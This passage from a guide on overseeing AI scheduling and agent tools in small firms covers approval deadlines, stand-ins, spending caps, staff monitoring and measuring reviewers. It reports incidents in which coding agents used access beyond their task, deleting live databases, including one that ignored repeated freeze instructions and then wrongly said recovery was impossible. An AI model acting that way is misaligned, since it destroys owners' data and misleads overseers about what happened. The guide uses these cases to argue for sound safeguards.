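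The owner can set the deadline by working backwards from the moment when the harm becomes difficult to undo. If vans leave at eight and finding a replacement takes half an hour, someone must answer by 7.30. The software should contact the second person before the deadline, perhaps halfway to it, so that they have time to respond.

### What happens if nobody answers

Every system has a default, even if the owner never chose it. Suppose the café's software has drafted next month's first rota, but the owner is in hospital and can't approve it.

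| Default | Where it suits | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Payments, refunds, warnings, cuts in hours | Staff don't know when they are working; an urgent customer gets no visit |
| Take the safest action | Gas work and other physical dangers | The safest action for one person may harm another |
| Use last week's rota | The same people working regular shifts | It ignores new holidays, illness and expired qualifications |
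| Let the output take effect | Small changes that are easy to reverse | It removes the check when nobody is watching |

Even a wait that is harmless at first needs a deadline. If the café publishes its rotas two weeks ahead, waiting does little harm in the first few days. After ten days the staff can no longer plan, and by the Monday morning nobody may turn up to open.

An advantage of reusing last week's rota is that everyone has already worked it. But if each of the nine staff has a 10% chance of being unavailable for one of their shifts, at least one person will be unable to cover a shift in 61% of weeks. The stand-in could publish the old rota as provisional and ask everyone to reply by the next evening.

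The safest action can be hard to choose. Leaving a boiler job unassigned protects the customer from an unqualified technician, but in January it may leave an elderly person without heating. The owner should write down the safest action for each kind of job, such as sending an electric heater while the company looks for a gas engineer.

A large cut in someone's hours should always wait for a person's decision.

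*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the main official advice on agents, recommends that organisations make agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It also recommends keeping part of a service running when another part fails. At the repair company, the phone assistant could keep taking messages after it loses access to the diary, as long as it stops promising appointment times.

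### When both approvers are away

Absence is the characteristic weakness of oversight in a small firm. The repair company has only two people who can approve an assignment. Suppose each is unavailable 15% of the time, which is 39 of the year's 260 weekdays. The chance that both are away is:

P(both away) = P(owner away) × P(coordinator away, given that the owner is away)

If their absences are independent, the second probability is also 15%, and the answer is 2.25%, or about six days a year.

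In practice, absences tend to coincide. Suppose 13 of each person's 39 days away are public holidays and a Christmas break that both take at the same time. If each person's other 26 days are scattered independently over the remaining 247 weekdays, they overlap on about three. Both people are then away on about 16 days a year, or 6% of weekdays, nearly three times the first estimate. The office may be closed on most of those days, but customers still ring and the assistant still makes bookings.

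Illness also spreads between two people who share an office. A couple who run a café together are even more likely to be away at the same time, since they probably go on holiday together and catch the same colds. If one is away on 80% of the days that the other is, both are away 12% of the time, or 31 days a year.

A rota for the managers fixes much of this. Suppose 28 of each manager's 39 days away are planned leave and 11 are unplanned. If they never take planned leave together, and take turns being on call over public holidays and Christmas in exchange for another day off, both are away on only about three days a year. This estimate still assumes they fall ill independently. No study seems to have measured how often both managers of a small firm are away at once, so an owner should count those days in last year's diary.

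Evenings and weekends leave a much bigger gap. An office open 40 hours a week is closed for 76% of the week. Dynamic Business summarises official Australian advice that includes the example of a chatbot answering simple questions in business hours, while an employee can monitor it. The risk is low but grows if the chatbot runs unattended around the clock and takes on harder questions. The repair company could let its assistant confirm visits during the day and take only provisional bookings at night.

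### Stand-ins with limited authority

The senior technician is the obvious stand-in at the repair company because he knows the work and the qualifications. While both managers are away, he could stop either tool, move or cancel a visit, and spend up to £200 on an urgent part. He couldn't change the software's rules, reduce anyone's hours or discipline a colleague, because those decisions can nearly always wait.

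He needs his own login, since the log would otherwise show his decisions as the coordinator's. He also needs practice. Four half-days a year at the coordinator's desk, while she is available to help, take 16 hours and cost about £560 at the ICO's hourly rate.

A technician who is out on jobs can't answer within five minutes, so the deadlines should be longer on days when he is in charge. If the company can't accept a longer deadline for a function, such as handling large orders, it should switch that function off for the day. If a firm has no possible stand-in, the owner might ask another local business to take urgent calls, without giving it access to staff records.

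### A database that disappeared on a Friday

PocketOS is a small software company that keeps reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. In April 2026 it gave a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a test copy of its system. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next.

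The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file and, in nine seconds, used it to delete the company's live database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. PocketOS could have prevented it by keeping the key where the agent couldn't find it, though the founder says he didn't know that a key created for managing web addresses could delete data. The hosting company, Railway, could have required a confirmation or a delay before deleting data.

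By Saturday morning, customers were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. The founder spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which left large gaps. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the founder still didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest.

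On Sunday the founder announced that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of hearing about the deletion (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). This doesn't fit the founder's first post, in which he said he had publicly alerted the chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply. Either way, finding someone able and willing to restore the data took far longer than restoring it.

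A Railway employee explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that the company had offsite copies for disasters all along. Customers could already undo deletions made through its website for 48 hours, and Railway now applies the same delay to commands from other software. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) after a similar command, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether the offsite copies could have saved that customer's data too.

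The rental firms may not have delegated anything to an AI agent themselves. They lost their bookings because their supplier had. A small firm should therefore ask each supplier these questions before it needs help:

- When can someone answer the phone, and does that include Saturdays?
- Who can authorise a recovery outside those hours?
- How old might the restored data be, and how long would it take to restore?
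- Do the supplier's own AI agents have access to live customer data?

A printed list would have helped the rental firms more than any support contract on that Saturday morning. The repair company could print the next day's jobs at five each afternoon, with names, addresses, phone numbers, times and technicians. If the software fails overnight, the vans can still leave, and the coordinator only has to handle changes and new calls by hand. Without the list, she would have to find out what the day's jobs were, if she could, and assign them all again. The list contains personal information, so she should lock it away and shred it after use.

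### Limits on AI agents

The cyber agencies wrote their guidance for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and much of it assumes the reader has a security team. It is based on expert judgement, not on measurements of how many incidents each recommendation prevents. A small firm can still use the basic ideas, and the published failures suggest why they matter.

An agent should have access only to what its task requires. The agencies' example of excessive access is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's. The repair company's phone assistant needs to see free slots and add visits, but it doesn't need access to the payroll or supplier accounts, or the ability to delete customer records.

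The firm's own systems also need to limit what outside agents can do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the AI assistant in the Australian gym case could remove another customer because the booking system didn't stop users from cancelling each other's reservations. An owner can test for this by logging in as one customer and trying to cancel a second customer's appointment, with that second customer's permission.

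Limits on an AI agent are safer when they don't rely on the agent following instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, used a coding agent from Replit to build an app. After nine days it deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. He could do little except type another instruction, because the tool couldn't enforce a freeze and the agent was experimenting on the live database.

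The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement. An owner in this position should ask the supplier's staff and try restoring the backup, since an agent's account of its own mistake may also be wrong.

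Replit now keeps the live database separate and doesn't let the agent modify it. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version only after the user approves them. PocketOS had also written rules against destructive commands, and they failed too. Such rules at best make a bad action less likely, but an agent without permission to delete anything can't do so unless it finds another way to get access.

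**Spending caps.** The repair company might allow its agent £150 per purchase and £300 a day. It needs both limits, because a limit on single purchases alone would still allow 20 orders of £149. A prepaid card or a separate bank account with a small balance enforces the cap even if the agent makes a mistake. The owner should also cap the bill for the AI itself. Before the deletion, Lemkin had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days on a $25-a-month plan.

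A cap on total losses can still allow many bad sales. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage the stock and set the prices at a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent's instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (Willison, *Project Vend*). Staff talked it into selling items, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025).

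People at both companies could have stepped in, but the experiment was meant to show what the agent would do. For the next phase, Anthropic added a second AI agent to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although The Decoder describes the overall results as mixed. Anthropic isn't a small firm, its employees were deliberately mischievous, and newer models may be harder to fool. A small shop could still use a simpler remedy and set its till to block any price below cost unless a person approves it.

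**Approval for irreversible actions.** The agencies want the organisation, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. For the repair company, these would include payments over the cap, deletions, and any message to more than, say, ten customers. The list should be short so that people don't start approving requests out of habit. Where approval isn't practical, a delay can provide some of the same protection. If the software holds cancellations for an hour, the coordinator has a chance to notice a strange batch.

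**Backups outside the agent's reach.** A firm should keep at least one copy of the diary and the customer list where the agent's login can't open it. A firm that closes at weekends should also ask for an undo period of at least four days, to allow for a public holiday. If an agent deletes the diary at five on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour undo period ends at five on Sunday, 16 hours before the coordinator returns on Monday morning. Someone should also restore a backup once or twice a year, because an untested backup may be empty or out of date.

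### Practising the stop

Closing a chat window may not stop an agent that is working through a list of tasks. The agent may still have messages waiting to go out or an order half placed. The coordinator needs a switch that ends the current task, and a way to cancel the agent's access to the diary and the bank card in case the switch fails. She also needs to know where calls go, because customers may get no answer if the company's number still forwards to an assistant she has switched off.

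A drill could take half an hour on a quiet afternoon:

1. The coordinator switches off the phone assistant and the dispatch software, and cancels their access to the diary.
2. The owner rings the company's number from his mobile to check that a person or a voicemail answers.
3. The coordinator looks for unsent messages, unpaid orders and other unfinished actions.
4. She assigns five jobs from the printed list.
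5. She restores access and checks that no bookings have vanished or appeared twice.

They should write down how long each step took. Four drills a year take both of them four hours in total and cost about £140. The agencies recommend testing incident procedures, but nobody seems to have measured how much this drill shortens a real failure.

After a real stop, the owner should find the cause before switching everything back on. If he can't find it, he could limit the assistant to taking messages for a week while the coordinator makes the bookings, then restore its other powers one at a time. At least one drill a year should take place while he and the coordinator are both out of the office, with the senior technician in charge.

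## Preventing misuse by managers and staff

Most checks on scheduling software are meant to find errors, which are results nobody wanted. Misuse is the use of the software, its data or authority over it in a way that the firm's rules or the law don't allow. Better data usually fixes an error but can make misuse worse. For example, a better tracker helps when the repair company's dispatch software shows a van in the wrong street, but it also lets an owner who is checking where a technician spends his lunch break watch him more closely.

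| Area | Error | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data about staff | A wrong setting gives a café waiter six late shifts | The owner gives him six late shifts because he asked about unpaid overtime |
| Job applications | A screening tool misreads a qualification | The firm says a manager decided, but nobody read the rejected applications |
| Confidential information | The coordinator emails a customer list to the wrong colleague | She pastes the list into a free chatbot that the owner hasn't approved |
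| Approvals | She approves eight hours for a technician who worked six | She does it knowingly, because he is her brother |

A wrong setting and a grudge can give a waiter the same bad rota, so someone who checks only the rota can't tell which caused it. Misuse isn't always malicious. A coordinator may just want to save an hour, and some firms sincerely believe that a person is making decisions that the AI actually makes.

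### Watching staff

In December 2024 the French regulator CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000 for monitoring its employees. CNIL withheld the name because the company is small, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France*. Software on some employees' computers detected when they stopped using the mouse and keyboard, tracked the websites they visited and took regular screenshots (PILA, *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring*, 2025).

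Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* describes a company where managers set the time between screenshots case by case. Supervisors could also use a phone app to watch and listen to office staff through cameras installed to prevent theft. A manager with these powers could easily single out an employee they disliked, although there is no report that anyone at this company did so.

Firms that send people out in vans collect similar data. CNIL also issued ten smaller penalties, totalling €97,000, after complaints about issues including the tracking of employees' company vehicles during breaks (IAPP's *CNIL issues 10 consolidated penalties to public, private entities*).

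Many larger firms have tools that could be used this way. The OECD's survey of managers in six countries also asked about tools that monitor and evaluate workers. The figures on conversations come from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

| Share of firms with tools that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
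|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor workers in any way | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitor conversations and messages | 55% | 6% | 8% |

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, reported by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. The software's logic was hard to follow for 27%, and 27% saw too little protection for workers' health. The survey's list of problems also included bias and staff not knowing about the software, but it left out managers using the software to punish or spy on people, which few would admit to in a telephone interview.

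Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. Guidelines were the most common. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives, but TUAC points out that these consultations were mainly with managers. The OECD says more research is needed to measure how well the safeguards work.

The OECD's summary doesn't break these results down by firm size. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) covers only firms with 20 or more employees, so the survey could have included the repair company but not the café. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in other surveys, large companies adopt these tools more often. The café is therefore less likely to have them than the table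 suggests.

### Rejections that nobody reviewed

Job applicants can rarely tell whether a person read their application. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*.

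The problem usually arose with low-scoring applicants. A tool scored each applicant's suitability for the job, and a hiring manager chose from a dashboard. In one of the ICO's case studies, the manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the "green" applicants and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red applicants' rejections as automated even though she clicks the button, so the same hiring round includes both human and automated decisions.

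The ICO didn't audit these employers or look at outcomes, so its findings can't show how many good applicants the tools rejected. The employers volunteered to talk and may be more careful than others, in which case the problem could be more widespread. But employers tended to use the tools for jobs that attract many applicants (the ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs), and a small firm can often read every application.

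Most of these employers seem to have been mistaken, not dishonest. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about applicants, and they agreed to act on its recommendations (ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026)). Employers who have read these findings have less excuse for still claiming that a manager reviews every applicant.

Suppose the repair company gets 120 applications for a gas technician's job. Reading each one for three minutes would take the owner six hours and cost £210 at the ICO's hourly rate. If 80 applicants lack the gas qualification, a yes-or-no question can screen them out first. A fixed requirement like this doesn't count as an automated decision. The owner can then read the other 40 applications in two hours, for £70, and doesn't need a score.

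### Confidential data in unapproved tools

Suppose the coordinator needs cover for next week and pastes her colleagues' sickness messages and the customers' addresses into a free chatbot. Even if the resulting plan is excellent, the company has given health information to a supplier it has no agreement with, and may not know how long the supplier will keep it.

Surveys of firms can't measure how often managers and staff misuse AI. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized firms continued to adopt off-the-shelf AI, but that its secure integration into their business remained uneven.

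A ban on AI tools may only move their use to employees' own phones. Fast Company Middle East recommends clear policies and a workplace where people feel comfortable saying how they use AI. No trial backs this advice, but staff who expect to be punished are unlikely to admit to using AI. The owner could pay for one approved tool and ask staff what else they use, promising not to penalise anyone for an honest answer. The owner should also list what staff must never enter into other tools, such as health details, addresses, pay and passwords. The coordinator can usually get the same help by writing "Technician A" and "Job 12" instead of identifying details.

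### What fraud cases show about controls

No study seems to have measured whether controls prevent misuse of scheduling software. The nearest large body of evidence is about people who steal from their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated in 143 countries. It compares the median loss at organisations that had each control with the median loss at those that didn't. The losses in this table combine organisations of all sizes.

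| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Organisations under 100 staff that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 41% |
| Automated or regular analysis of data | $70,000 | $150,000 | 17% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 16% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8% |
| Hotline for reports | $100,000 | $150,000 | 24% |

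Losses were 55% lower at organisations with management review, and the frauds there typically lasted 10 months instead of 18. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, at $126,000, but the median for the largest organisations was almost as high, at $123,000. The gap varies a lot between editions of the study. The Journal of Accountancy (2018) reported losses of $200,000 for the smaller organisations and $104,000 for the others in that year's edition, and no difference in 2016.

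These comparisons don't prove that the controls reduced the losses, because an organisation that reviews its managers' work may also hire more carefully and keep better accounts. Size probably explains little of the difference, since median losses are similar at small and large organisations.

Controls can also lower the median loss simply by exposing small frauds. Suppose two firms each suffer three frauds, of $10,000, $60,000 and $200,000. One has management review and finds all three, so its median loss is $60,000. The other misses the smallest, so the median of its two known losses is $130,000. The first firm's median is 54% lower, although its reviews didn't prevent any of the losses.

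However, the study includes only organisations where someone committed fraud and an examiner investigated it. If reviews stop some people from attempting fraud, these figures do not include that benefit.

Fraud is also only a rough guide to the misuse of AI. The closest match is payroll fraud, such as a coordinator approving hours that her brother didn't work. It featured in 13% of fraud cases at organisations with fewer than 100 staff, compared with 8% at larger ones. But employers want to find fraud because they lose money to it. An owner who punishes a waiter through the rota may lose nothing and doesn't want to be found out, so controls that the owner runs won't protect the waiter.

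### Telling staff and letting them object

UK and EU law already gives workers some rights to information and review, but a notice helps staff only if it describes what the tool does. One privacy policy in the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* told applicants that screening "may be automated" without explaining which tools the employer used or how it used them.

Knowing that their employer's AI collects data may not be enough to reassure workers. The OECD's *AI and work* draws on surveys of workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Among those who said their employer's AI collected data, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform. More than half in each sector worried that the data would lead to decisions biased against them.

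A notice should therefore also limit what the employer may do. The repair company's notice could read: "The software records where each van is during working hours, so that we can assign jobs and tell customers when you will arrive. We don't track breaks or use the records to discipline anyone." A technician who later receives a warning based on his van's location can show that the company broke its promise. No study seems to have tested whether such notices reduce misuse.

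Staff also need a way to challenge a decision. In another of the ICO's case studies, an employer's emails told applicants they could ask for a human review, but the employer had no process for handling the requests. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected applicants rarely questioned a decision, and the ICO couldn't explain why. An owner shouldn't take silence as approval, because people can't challenge a decision if they don't know how it was made.

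At the repair company, an employee could send an objection to whichever manager didn't make the decision and get a written answer within five working days. The owner can test this once a year by asking a technician to send a practice objection and seeing whether anyone replies.

### Consultation and training

The OECD's surveys show that workers report better outcomes from AI where employers train and consult them, but the training and consultation may not be the cause. An employer whose software makes work easier has less to fear from asking staff about it, and one who already treats people well is more likely to offer training.

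Milanez's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* provides more direct evidence from a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers varied a simulated management system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the system and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the work. This shows that agreement is possible, but a simulation with workers from three firms can't show that consultation prevents a manager from misusing a real system.

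More European workplaces that use digital technology are consulting employees about its effects on health and safety, but most still do not. The share rose from 24% in 2019 to 35% in 2024, according to EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns*. Small firms are exempt from the EU's general duties to inform and consult workers, as De Micheli and colleagues note.

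The café owner can consult her eight employees without a works council. Before she turns on a new feature, she could hold a 20-minute meeting to ask what they would hate her to do with the data. If they earn £15 an hour and her time is worth £35 an hour, the meeting costs about £52. Employees may be reluctant to criticise the plan in front of her, so she could also collect unsigned notes.

### Limiting access and recording its use

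Several people at the French real estate company could use the same administrator account, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). CNIL treated this as a serious security risk. Sharing an account also makes any log of who looked at an employee's records less reliable.

ACFE's comparison doesn't include limits on access, so the case for them rests on examples like this one and on the common-sense point that a coordinator who can't open payroll records can't leak them. Owners are harder to limit because they can usually give themselves any permission. The most reliable limit is not to have the data. The repair company could set its trackers to switch off outside working hours and delete locations after 30 days, which would be long enough to settle most customer complaints.

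The evidence for activity records is somewhat stronger. Organisations that analysed their data for signs of fraud typically found it after 9 months, compared with 16 months in other organisations, though again the analysis may not explain the difference. At the repair company, the log should show who approved overtime, who changed a rule and who opened a technician's location history. It shouldn't record the technicians' every movement, because managers could then use it to watch them.

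Someone also has to read the records. Suppose the owner spends ten minutes a month adding up each technician's overtime, and finds that 40 of the 60 hours the coordinator approved went to one of the 22 technicians. That technician may be the only one willing to work Saturdays, so the owner should ask before he accuses anyone.

Holidays can also expose problems. When the senior technician stands in for the coordinator, he handles approvals that normally only she sees. The ACFE lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign of fraud, and cases with that sign had a median loss of $250,000.

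### When the owner is the problem

Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds in ACFE's study, but the median loss they caused was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for employees. Their frauds typically lasted 23 months, while those by employees lasted 8. Owners have access to more money, which explains part of the difference, but they are also harder to challenge.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and suppliers. A small firm doesn't need a telephone hotline to receive them, because people now report by email and online forms more often than by phone.

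In ACFE's study, employees' tips exposed frauds about 1.2 times as often where staff had fraud training, after allowing for how many organisations provided it. ACFE says that training made employees more than twice as likely to submit such a tip, because 71% of the employees who did so had received training. But 67% of all the organisations in the study trained their employees, so most tips would come from trained people anyway.

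The repair company's accountant could receive reports about the coordinator or a technician, but he is a poor choice for complaints about the owner, who pays him. Staff also need the contact details of someone the owner can't dismiss, such as a trade union, the data protection regulator or, in the UK, the employment advice service Acas. CNIL inspected the French real estate company after several complaints, so complaining to a regulator can work even against a small firm. But a regulator may take months to act, and an employee in a firm of nine can't easily stay anonymous.

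### Objections about cost and formality

Basic safeguards are cheap. The café owner might spend about £320 in the first year: an hour writing a notice (£35), the staff meeting (£52), ten minutes a month reading the log (£70 a year) and two hours of an outside adviser's time to hear complaints (£160). Small firms still have good reason to worry about cost. De Micheli and colleagues expect that differing national rules would add compliance costs mostly for small and medium-sized firms and for companies that operate in several countries.

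Skipping the meeting may cost more than it saves, because an owner wastes the subscription to a rota builder if her staff refuse to use it. In the OECD survey, firms that hadn't adopted algorithmic management gave high cost as their main reason, and staff resistance came second in every country except the United States.

Trust alone gives staff little to rely on when they disagree with the owner, so written rules are useful even in a close-knit firm. Other owners will say, with some justification, that such rules feel cold, but they can be short. The French real estate company said it had told employees about the software orally and used it for only 11 weeks, according to Mooney, and CNIL fined it anyway. A single written page would at least have let employees compare what the company promised with what it did.

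How formal the safeguards are should depend more on the data than on the number of employees. If the café's software records only who is available and who can make coffee, a short notice and an outside contact are probably enough. A cleaning firm with eight staff that tracks their phones all day needs every safeguard in this section, and its owner should first ask whether she needs the tracking.

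## Measuring whether the checks work

The owner of the repair company can easily see that the coordinator approved 72 of this week's 80 flagged jobs and overrode the other eight. To find out whether her checks prevent mistakes, he also has to know which of the 80 assignments were wrong and what happened to them.

### Two coordinators with the same override rate

Two coordinators can have the same override rate but leave different numbers of errors. Suppose each reviews the same 80 flagged assignments, 8 of which are wrong, and overrides 8, a rate of 10%. The first corrects all 8 errors. The second corrects only 2, and her other 6 changes replace a suitable technician with an unsuitable one. Her list goes out with 12 wrong assignments, 4 more than if nobody had reviewed it.

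Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If overrides fall by half, the software may have improved, or the coordinator may have stopped reading its suggestions.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They also describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer looks for evidence that something is wrong. The reviewer can miss a bad output or reject a good one, so the owner has to count both errors. This table uses invented figures for four weeks in which the software makes 48 mistakes, 32 of them in flagged jobs.

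| Measure | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Errors the coordinator found, divided by all errors in the jobs she checked | 22 of 32, or 69% |
| Wrong overrides | Overrides that replaced a good assignment with a worse one | 6 of 28 |
| Errors that reach customers or staff | Wrong assignments still in place when the vans leave | 32 (26 that she didn't find and 6 that she introduced) |
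| Time to correction | Median time between an error taking effect and someone fixing it | 50 minutes |
| Hours spent | All time spent reviewing | 8 |

Her review reduced the errors from 48 to 32, so it prevented 16, at half an hour each. If the owner had counted only the 22 errors she found, he would have overestimated the benefit of her review. He should also list dangerous errors separately.

The number of errors that reach customers can also fall because the supplier fixed a fault in the software. The catch rate helps him distinguish this from better checking, but it is the hardest of the five to measure. Technicians' job sheets reveal many of the errors the coordinator missed, but some never show up anywhere.

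### Planting errors safely

The owner can avoid this problem by planting errors, since he then knows how many there are. Similarly, airport security software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray pictures of luggage and records whether the screener notices.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how well 813 managers in human resources and finance found errors planted in documents. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Managers who believed that an AI tool had drafted the documents found about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of the passages they flagged contained an error. Of the managers who registered for the study, 9% worked in firms with up to 50 employees and 13% in firms with 51 to 200.

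The managers were also poor judges of their own checking. They could request a further review, which earned them a reward if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and a penalty if they had caught most of them. Only about 58% of the main comparison group made the choice that fitted their results, and about half would have done so by chance. Asking the coordinator how thorough she was is therefore not a reliable way for an owner to assess her checking.

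At the repair company, the owner could plant two errors a week for ten weeks, like this:

1. He tells the coordinator that he will run tests, without saying when, and promises in writing that the results won't count against her.
2. He picks real mistakes from the log, such as two distant visits with the same start time, and changes the details.
3. He puts them into a copy of tomorrow's flagged list and writes down what he changed. The live schedule stays as it is.
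4. The coordinator marks the problems on the copy. He then shows her the two planted ones, and she makes only the real corrections in the live schedule.
5. He counts any good assignments that she marked as wrong.

Testing on a copy of the schedule ensures that a forgotten test can't harm a customer. A copy is essential for tests involving gas work, payments or anyone's pay. If the software only lets the reviewer check the live schedule, the owner should plant only harmless errors and have the software restore the correct assignments an hour before the vans leave, even if the reviewer missed the errors.

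Two planted errors raise the number in her list from about eight to ten, so it still looks ordinary. Planting all 20 on one morning would be quicker, but she would probably notice and check more carefully than usual. At ten minutes a week, preparing the tests takes the owner an hour and 40 minutes in total, which costs about £58 at the ICO's hourly rate.

If two people review assignments, both should get the same planted errors so that neither has an easier test. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the registered plan for the experiment with managers, gives everyone the same drafts and errors but rotates the order of the documents so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same one.

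The café owner can't plant the errors herself, because she would recognise them. An employee could alter three shifts in a copy of an old rota for her to check, or the supplier could add a practice mode.

### What a score of 14 out of 20 shows

Suppose the coordinator finds 14 of the 20 planted errors. Her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. She may be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to about half of them. If she finds 17 in the next round, the interval is 64% to 95%. The two intervals overlap so much that the improvement could easily be luck.

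If a reviewer finds 70 of 100 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%, but planting that many at two a week takes almost a year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results before judging an airport screener, and using a large set of planted items that resemble real threats. The owner of a small firm will rarely have enough results to rank two reviewers, and should use the missed errors mainly for training.

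Random samples have a similar limit. If the owner checks 40 random jobs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 7%, even if his checking is perfect. At a true rate of 7.2%, the chance that 40 random jobs contain no errors is:

(1 − 0.072)^40 = 0.05, or 5%

So even after a clean sample, there could still be as many as 29 errors among the week's 400 jobs. If the owner notices only 70% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Four clean weeks, with 160 jobs checked and no errors missed, would lower the limit to about 1.9%.

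### How long a before-and-after comparison takes

Suppose 12 errors a week reach customers, and the owner hopes that a new review routine will cut them to 8. He counts the errors for some weeks before the change and for the same number of weeks after it. If errors arrive independently, the number of weeks he needs on each side is approximately:

weeks = 7.85 × (errors before + errors after) ÷ (errors before − errors after)²

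The 7.85 is based on the conventional choices of an 80% chance that the owner detects the fall if it is real (80% power) and a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none. For the repair company, the answer is 7.85 × 20 ÷ 16, or about 10 weeks on each side.

A firm a tenth of its size might have 40 jobs and 1.2 errors a week. To detect the same proportional fall, to 0.8, it needs 7.85 × 2 ÷ 0.16, or about 98 weeks on each side. That is nearly four years in total, and by then the software and half of the staff will probably have changed. A much larger fall, from 1.2 to 0.3, would take about 15 weeks on each side to detect.

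Ten weeks is enough for the repair company only if the owner counts every error. If he checks only a random tenth of the jobs, he sees an average of 1.2 errors a week before the change and 0.8 after it, so he also needs 98 weeks. He should compare every assignment with the job sheets, at least during the test. Software may be able to do most of this matching.

Errors often come in groups, because one wrong setting can spoil several visits. If they always came in pairs, the repair company would need about 20 weeks on each side of the comparison. Counting separate causes rather than individual errors avoids overstating the evidence, but the company would still need just as many weeks.

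A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the new routine from everything else that changed. Boiler repairs surge in winter, so a test that runs from September to January might make a good routine look bad. The owner could instead toss a coin at the start of each fortnight to decide which of the two weeks uses the new routine. This spreads the busy season over both routines, although the coordinator may carry good habits from one week into the next.

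### Pooling results from many firms

Very small firms have to pool their data if they want to know whether a review routine works. Ten firms that each have 1.2 errors a week have about 12 between them. If they all adopt the same routine and it has a similar effect in each firm, they can learn from about 10 weeks of data before the change and 10 weeks after it what one firm would need almost four years to find out.

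A software vendor is best placed to organise this, because its clients use the same product and it already holds the logs. But it has a commercial interest in the result. A franchise has similar branches and procedures, though managers may hide mistakes from a franchisor that can end their contracts. A trade body has less reason to favour a product, but its members use different software and would first have to agree on what counts as an error. In each case, firms can share weekly counts without naming staff or customers.

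*Raising Retail Productivity through Data Pooling* (Park and colleagues, 2026) is a registered trial of a different use of pooled data, with 1,000 shops in Lusaka, Zambia. All the shops get an app for managing stock. Some also get AI recommendations of cheaper suppliers, based on data from either a smaller or a larger group of similar shops, and others get recommendations of products to sell. The trial could show whether bigger pools produce more useful advice, but it doesn't test how shopkeepers check that advice.

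### What trials in small firms have varied

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned different oversight arrangements to firms with fewer than 250 employees. The closest trials varied access to AI, information about it, or help with using it.

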